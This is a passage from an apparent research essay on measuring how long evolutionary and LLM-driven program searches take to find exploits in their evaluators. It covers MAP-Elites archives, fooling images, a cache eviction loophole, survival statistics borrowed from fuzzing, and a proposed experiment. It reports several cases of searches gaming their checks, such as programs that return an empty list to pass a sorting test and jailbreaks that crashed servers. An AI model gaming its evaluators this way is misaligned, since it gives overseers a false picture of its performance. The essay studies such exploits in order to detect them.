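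A descriptor tied to the loophole would work better. In the transaction scheduling task, the number of transactions scheduled would have separated the exploits from the honest programs. In the cache eviction runs, where OpenEvolve's archive didn't keep the exploit out, the number of tokens kept would have done the same. But a designer who thinks of counting the tokens can make the evaluator reject programs that keep too many. Descriptors are more useful against unforeseen exploits if they measure general features that many kinds of cheating are likely to change, such as running time, memory use or output size.

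### Lucky scores

If the evaluator is noisy, MAP-Elites collects candidates that were merely lucky. Suppose 50 equally good candidates compete for each cell, and the random error in their scores has a standard deviation of 10 points. In each cell, the luckiest of the 50 stays, with a recorded score that is on average about 22 points too high. The basic algorithm never scores it again, so a slightly better candidate with ordinary luck can't replace it.

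Scoring the occupants again usually shows which ones were lucky, because their scores fall. It doesn't expose an exploit like the empty list, which gets the same high score every time.

Some exploits work only occasionally, which makes them harder to tell from luck. The network that made the platforms blink in Q\*bert seems to have done so in only some of its games. If MAP-Elites happened to score it on one of those games, the network would keep its cell with an enormous score. Its average over many games would be much lower, but still better than ordinary play. An archive with noisy scores could therefore preserve an unreliable exploit that a search with fresh scores in every round might lose. People would have more time to notice the exploit, but they would also have to sort through many candidates that had scored well by luck.

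### Archives and single targets on the same classifier

The closest comparisons between MAP-Elites and ordinary search on a score with known exploits used image classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues evolved their fooling images with MAP-Elites, so a single run could look for images of every class. They say that evolving images for one class at a time gave the same results, and that they chose MAP-Elites because it was more computationally efficient, but they do not show the data. If they are right, the archive reduced the computation needed to find exploits for many classes, but it may not have made the first exploit appear any sooner.

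The same three researchers made a more direct comparison in 2015 using Innovation Engines, a method that also combined MAP-Elites with a neural network as the judge. Mouret and Clune report that it produced higher-scoring candidates in each cell than a separate search for each cell did. One likely reason is "goal switching", in which a mutated candidate from one cell becomes the best yet for another, sometimes distant, cell.

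Higher classifier scores don't always mean more exploits. Lehman and colleagues report that people could recognise many of the images from Innovation Engines. The researchers entered some in a juried student art exhibition at the University of Wyoming, and the evolved piece won an award. The jury accepted 35.5 percent of submissions and gave awards to 21.3 percent. The comparison is good evidence that an archive can raise classifier scores, but it can't show how much of the increase came from images that only fooled the classifier.

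Goal switching could also turn one exploit into several. Nguyen and colleagues found that the network labeled one kind of image as three types of lizard, and another kind as three types of small, fluffy dog. Within a run, images for related classes tended to be similar, but a different run produced a different kind. A designer who wants to know how many ways an evaluator can be fooled should therefore run the search several times, even if a single archive already looks varied.

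Finding exploits quickly is sometimes the goal. Lehman and colleagues report that Feldt's aircraft experiment led to ideas about using evolution to find software bugs and explore unusual behaviour. MAP-Elites seems well suited to this because each run produces a map of high-scoring solutions to inspect.

Neither classifier comparison reports how many evaluations it took to find the first exploit with and without an archive. The fooling experiment on digits reports when exploits appeared, but only for runs with MAP-Elites. The maze experiments counted evaluations for both kinds of search, but they counted how many it took to reach the intended goal rather than an exploit.

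## How could the time to an exploit be measured?

The most obvious measure, the average time over the runs that found an exploit, can rank two searches in the wrong order. Suppose search A finds an exploit in all ten of its runs, after 400 evaluations on average. Search B finds an exploit in only two of its ten runs, after 100 and 200 evaluations, and its other eight runs end at 1,000 evaluations without finding one. The average over successful runs is 400 evaluations for A and 150 for B, but B used 8,300 evaluations to find two exploits, or 4,150 per exploit, compared with 400 for A.

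B's eight other runs are censored. Each shows only that an exploit would have taken more than 1,000 evaluations. Entering them in the average as 1,000 gives 830, which is still far too low.

A different problem arises when someone notices an exploit only at the end of a run, because the time to the exploit then has a known upper limit but no exact value. Of the five shorter cache eviction runs, three are censored and the other two have undated exploits.

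### An estimate from the cache eviction runs

Those five runs still allow a rough estimate, because the calculation needs only the share of runs that had found the exploit by iteration 500. If each iteration has the same chance *e* of producing the exploit, a run avoids it for 500 iterations with probability (1 − *e*)⁵⁰⁰. Three of the five runs avoided it, so:

(1 − *e*)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.6, which gives *e* ≈ 0.001 per iteration

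median wait = 0.69/*e* ≈ 680 iterations

Five runs give only a rough estimate. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for two successes in five runs is about 5 to 85 percent. Converting those bounds in the same way gives a median between about 180 and about 6,400 iterations.

The estimate is only illustrative because it treats the five runs as repeats of one experiment, although their settings differed and this could have changed the rate. Poudel and colleagues also used the same random seed for four of the five. Suppose 40 percent of settings lead to the exploit within 100 iterations and the other 60 percent never do. Two exploits in five runs would then be the most likely result, but most runs would never find the exploit, however long they lasted.

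The calculation also assumes a constant rate and extends it past iteration 500, where the data end. The long run is only a weak check on this assumption because it started from a different program. Its late exploit is consistent with the estimated rate, at which about a third of runs would still have no exploit at iteration 1,073.

### When no run finds an exploit

If *n* runs all fail to find an exploit, a statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper limit on *p*, the chance that each run finds one, at about 3/*n*. At that value of *p*, the chance that all *n* runs miss is about 5 percent. Twenty runs without an exploit give a limit of about 15 percent.

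The rule also applies to evaluations if the rate is constant. If 20 runs of 500 evaluations each find no exploit, the rule limits the rate to about 3 in 10,000 evaluations, which means an average wait of at least about 3,300 evaluations. Oved and colleagues found no scheduling exploit in 118 winning programs. If the chance of one was the same in each run, the rule gives an upper limit of about 2.5 percent of such runs.

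The shortcut is too crude for very few runs. After three runs without an exploit, it gives a limit of 100 percent, while the exact calculation gives 63 percent. Poudel and colleagues recommend at least three random seeds before claiming that a search can get from one kind of eviction policy to another. Three runs would be too few to rule out an exploit, since one that appears in 40 percent of runs would be absent from all three about 22 percent of the time.

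### Running times in optimisation research

Researchers who compare optimisation algorithms have long had to deal with runs that fail. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, describe the statistics behind a widely used platform for such comparisons. Their main measure counts how many evaluations an algorithm needs to reach a target score:

expected running time = evaluations in all runs / number of successful runs

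For a successful run, the total includes only the evaluations up to the success. The result estimates how many evaluations the search would use if it were restarted until it succeeded. In the example above, search B fails four times for each success, so its expected running time is 4 × 1,000 evaluations for the failures plus 150 for the success, or 4,150 evaluations. The measure is still used, for instance in *Beyond Numerical Features* (2026), which applies it to 12 optimisers.

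A researcher can apply expected running time to exploits by treating the first exploit as the target. The three censored cache eviction runs contribute 1,500 iterations in total, and the other two contribute between 1 and 500 each, so the expected running time is between 751 and 1,250 iterations. This estimate doesn't assume a constant rate, but it describes a search that restarts every 500 iterations, and it is just as uncertain, because there were only two successes. Hansen and colleagues warn that even four successes in 15 runs are not significantly different from none in 15. With no successes, the expected running time is undefined.

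Researchers also plot a run-length distribution, which shows the share of all runs that have reached the target within each number of evaluations. Failed runs still count in the total. The plot can distinguish two searches that have the same expected running time when one finds exploits steadily and the other finds them either at once or never.

John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, used a measure that answers a more cautious question, namely how many evaluations give a 99 percent chance of success. Walker, Edwards and Messom (2007), in *The Reliability of Confidence Intervals for Computational Effort Comparisons*, set out the calculation. If *P* is the share of runs that succeed by generation *i*, and *M* is the population size:

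runs needed = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − *P*)

effort = (*i* + 1) × *M* × runs needed

The formula uses *i* + 1 because the generations are numbered from zero. Koza's computational effort is the lowest value of this over all generations. In one test problem, a program has to steer an artificial ant along a trail of food. With a population of 500, 8.7 percent of 27,755 runs had succeeded by generation 18. Each successful run had made at most 9,500 evaluations by then, but a 99 percent chance of at least one success takes about 50 runs of that length, or roughly 479,000 evaluations.

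For the cache eviction runs, the same formula gives about nine runs of 500 iterations. If 40 percent is the right success rate, a designer would need about 4,500 iterations to be nearly sure of seeing that exploit before relying on the evaluator.

Koza's measure is hard to estimate well. Walker and colleagues found that even an 80 percent confidence interval was on average more than half as wide as the true value. In *Reliability of performance measures in tree-based Genetic Programming*, Fernández Barrero recommends reporting the success probability or the average number of evaluations to a solution instead. This recommendation seems right for exploits too, provided the average includes the evaluations used in failed runs.

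Walker and colleagues also tried to fit standard statistical distributions to the generations at which runs succeeded. The normal distribution fitted one problem very well but failed every test on another. On some problems, the share of successful runs seemed to level off below 100 percent. A formula with a constant rate would not show this, so plotting the times themselves is safer.

### How fuzzing researchers measure time to a bug

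Fuzzing is a useful comparison because it is also a largely blind search for faults, and fuzzing researchers report how long it takes to find them. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Many fuzzers make new inputs by randomly changing old ones, and keep the new inputs that run parts of the program no earlier input reached.

In *Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) put 118 known bugs back into seven open-source programs. They added code beside each bug to record when an input first reached it and when one first triggered it. They then ran seven fuzzers on these programs, ten times each for 24 hours and ten times for seven days, which took 200,000 processor-hours.

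Many runs never found a given bug, so the team used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The curve shows the share of runs still without the bug. It starts at 1 and, each time a run finds the bug, falls by this rule:

new value = old value × (1 − *d*/*n*)

Here *d* is the number of runs that find the bug at that moment, and *n* is the number that were still going just before then and had not yet found it.

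Suppose five runs search for an exploit. One finds it at evaluation 200, one crashes at 300, one finds it at 400, and two reach the limit of 500 without finding it. The curve falls to 0.8 at evaluation 200. The crashed run leaves the count at 300, so at 400 one of the three remaining runs finds the exploit and the curve falls to 0.8 × 2/3, or 0.53. This method counts the crashed run up to evaluation 300 without requiring a guess about what it would have done next.

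The method assumes that runs stop for reasons unrelated to how close they were to an exploit, which may not be true. For example, AlphaEvolve's overlong jailbreaks crashed servers. If such a crash ends the run, recording it as an ordinary interruption would hide the exploit. The method also requires the time at which each exploit appeared. Without those times, the five short cache eviction runs give only one point on the curve, at iteration 500, where 60 percent of runs had no exploit.

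Hazimeh and colleagues found large gaps between reaching a bug and triggering it. Every fuzzer reached one bug in the encryption library OpenSSL within about 10 seconds, but triggering it took up to 20 hours on average. The same distinction would be useful for exploits, because a search may reach an evaluator's flawed check almost immediately and still take a long time to produce a candidate that exploits it.

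The length of the runs also affected which fuzzer looked best. Honggfuzz triggered bugs fastest in the 24-hour runs. But after the first day of the seven-day runs, MOPT-AFL triggered 11 bugs that honggfuzz never triggered.

One bug provides some evidence that partial credit helps fuzzers find faults faster. Triggering it required an image file with a section labelled "eXIF". Honggfuzz triggered it early in every run, while most of the fuzzers based on AFL did not trigger it reliably. Hazimeh and colleagues think this is because honggfuzz detects when part of a label matches, so it can build up the label in steps. These steps resemble the rewarded steps towards EQU in Avida.

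Fuzzing times can't substitute for exploit times, because fuzzers mostly select inputs that cover new code, and a crash is much easier to recognise than an undeserved score. Fuzzing research has also had reporting problems. Hazimeh and colleagues cite a review of 32 fuzzing papers, none of which gave enough detail to support its claims of improvement.

### Estimating what the search has not found

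The time to the first exploit is a poor predictor of how long the others will take. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) ran two fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs for a total of more than four processor-years. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs, but finding each additional bug in the same time required multiplying the number of machines. Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by dividing the recorded times and assumed that sharing the work added no overhead, so the result is really about the number of inputs tested.

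Their explanation is that a few faults are common and very many are rare. Suppose each evaluation has a 1 in 100 chance of finding an evaluator's most common exploit, a 1 in 200 chance of finding the next, 1 in 400 for the third, and so on. The search finds its first exploit after about 50 evaluations on average, but takes an average of 51,200 to find the tenth most common. Once the search has found the most common ones, each doubling of the evaluations adds about one more. This pattern doesn't hold if there is only one exploit or if all of them are equally common. Nobody has measured how common the different exploits are in real evaluators.

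Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows a method from ecology to estimate what a search has missed. Ecologists who survey insects in a rainforest can estimate the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species from the number of species they have seen exactly once:

chance of a new species ≈ species seen exactly once / insects examined

This is the Good–Turing estimate. For a search, candidates replace insects and kinds of behaviour replace species. If a search has scored 10,000 candidates and 50 kinds of behaviour have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next candidate does something new is about 0.5 percent. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if testing has found no error, this figure is also an upper bound on the chance that the next test finds one, because an error would be a new kind of behaviour.

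For 10,000 candidates, the rule of three gives a much lower limit of 0.03 percent, but someone must check every candidate for exploits. With the Good–Turing estimate, people could inspect one candidate of each kind, but only if the classification never groups an exploit with an honest candidate. Designers face the same difficulty with behaviour descriptors.

Böhme tested the method on six programs with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing and found it reasonably accurate. But when a fuzzer uses feedback, its chance of finding a particular error rises during the run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* and propose estimators to deal with it. Evolutionary search should have the same problem, because selection keeps changing the parents.

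### An experiment to separate the factors

The published cases differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell from them how much coverage, search space and diversity each contribute. An experiment could plant a loophole in the evaluator and vary each factor separately. Sorting would be a suitable task because the programs run in milliseconds and their output is easy to check.

| Factor | Lower setting | Higher setting |
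|---|---|---|
| Evaluator coverage | The output must be in order | The output must also have the right length |
| Search space | Delete, copy and swap existing statements | Also insert statements from a library |
| Diversity | Discard the lowest scorers in the population | Each child competes only with its own parent |

A program can pass an evaluator with lower coverage by returning an empty list, and one with higher coverage by repeating one number as many times as necessary. A second, correct evaluator would also test every candidate, but the search would not use its results. The time of the exploit would be recorded automatically when a candidate first passed the faulty evaluator and failed the correct one.

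The researchers would measure the size of the loophole by making a million random edits to the starting program with each set of operators and counting the edits that produce an exploit. This count gives *e* at the start of the search. If they found no exploits, they would plant a larger loophole. If coverage and search space matter only because they change *e*, the waits should be roughly proportional to 1/*e* in every version of the experiment. If they aren't, the route to the exploit matters as well.

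The three factors have eight combinations. With 50 random seeds for each and 10,000 evaluations per run, the experiment would have 400 runs and four million evaluations. If half of the runs found an exploit, the researchers could measure the effect of each factor on the rate to within a factor of about 1.3. They could measure how much one factor changes the effect of another to within a factor of about 1.7. For example, a freer search space might matter more when coverage is low. By comparison, the upper end of the interval from the five cache eviction runs is 35 times the lower end.

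Every run should continue to 10,000 evaluations even if a program gets a perfect score earlier. Otherwise, an early solution would hide later exploits. The correct evaluator should also run separately from the faulty one. Hazimeh and colleagues had to design their monitoring code carefully, because branches in the monitor could have steered a fuzzer that searches for new branches toward the bugs.

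An LLM-driven version would have to be much smaller. The long cache eviction run took about three weeks for 1,500 iterations, and at that speed four million iterations would take one machine more than 150 years. A sorting task would be faster, but a language model has been trained on so many sorting programs that it might solve the task at once. The researchers would therefore need a less common problem.

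### What every report should contain

Most researchers will never run such an experiment, but they could make their ordinary runs usable for other people's estimates by reporting:

- every run they started, with its settings and random seed, including runs that crashed and runs from before they repaired the evaluator
- the number of evaluations in each run, and whether that number includes duplicates and candidates rejected by a quick test
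- the evaluation at which the first exploit appeared, or the earliest and latest it could have been
- when the exploit took the lead, and when a person noticed it
- which candidates someone checked for exploits, and how
- why each run stopped
- what the evaluator checked, and any changes to it between runs

Most of this could be measured after the run if every scored candidate were saved in order. Once someone discovers a loophole, they can write a check for it and apply it to the saved candidates without repeating the search. For the cache eviction exploit, the check would only need to count the returned tokens. The saved candidates have to include those the search discarded, because the first exploit may be among them.
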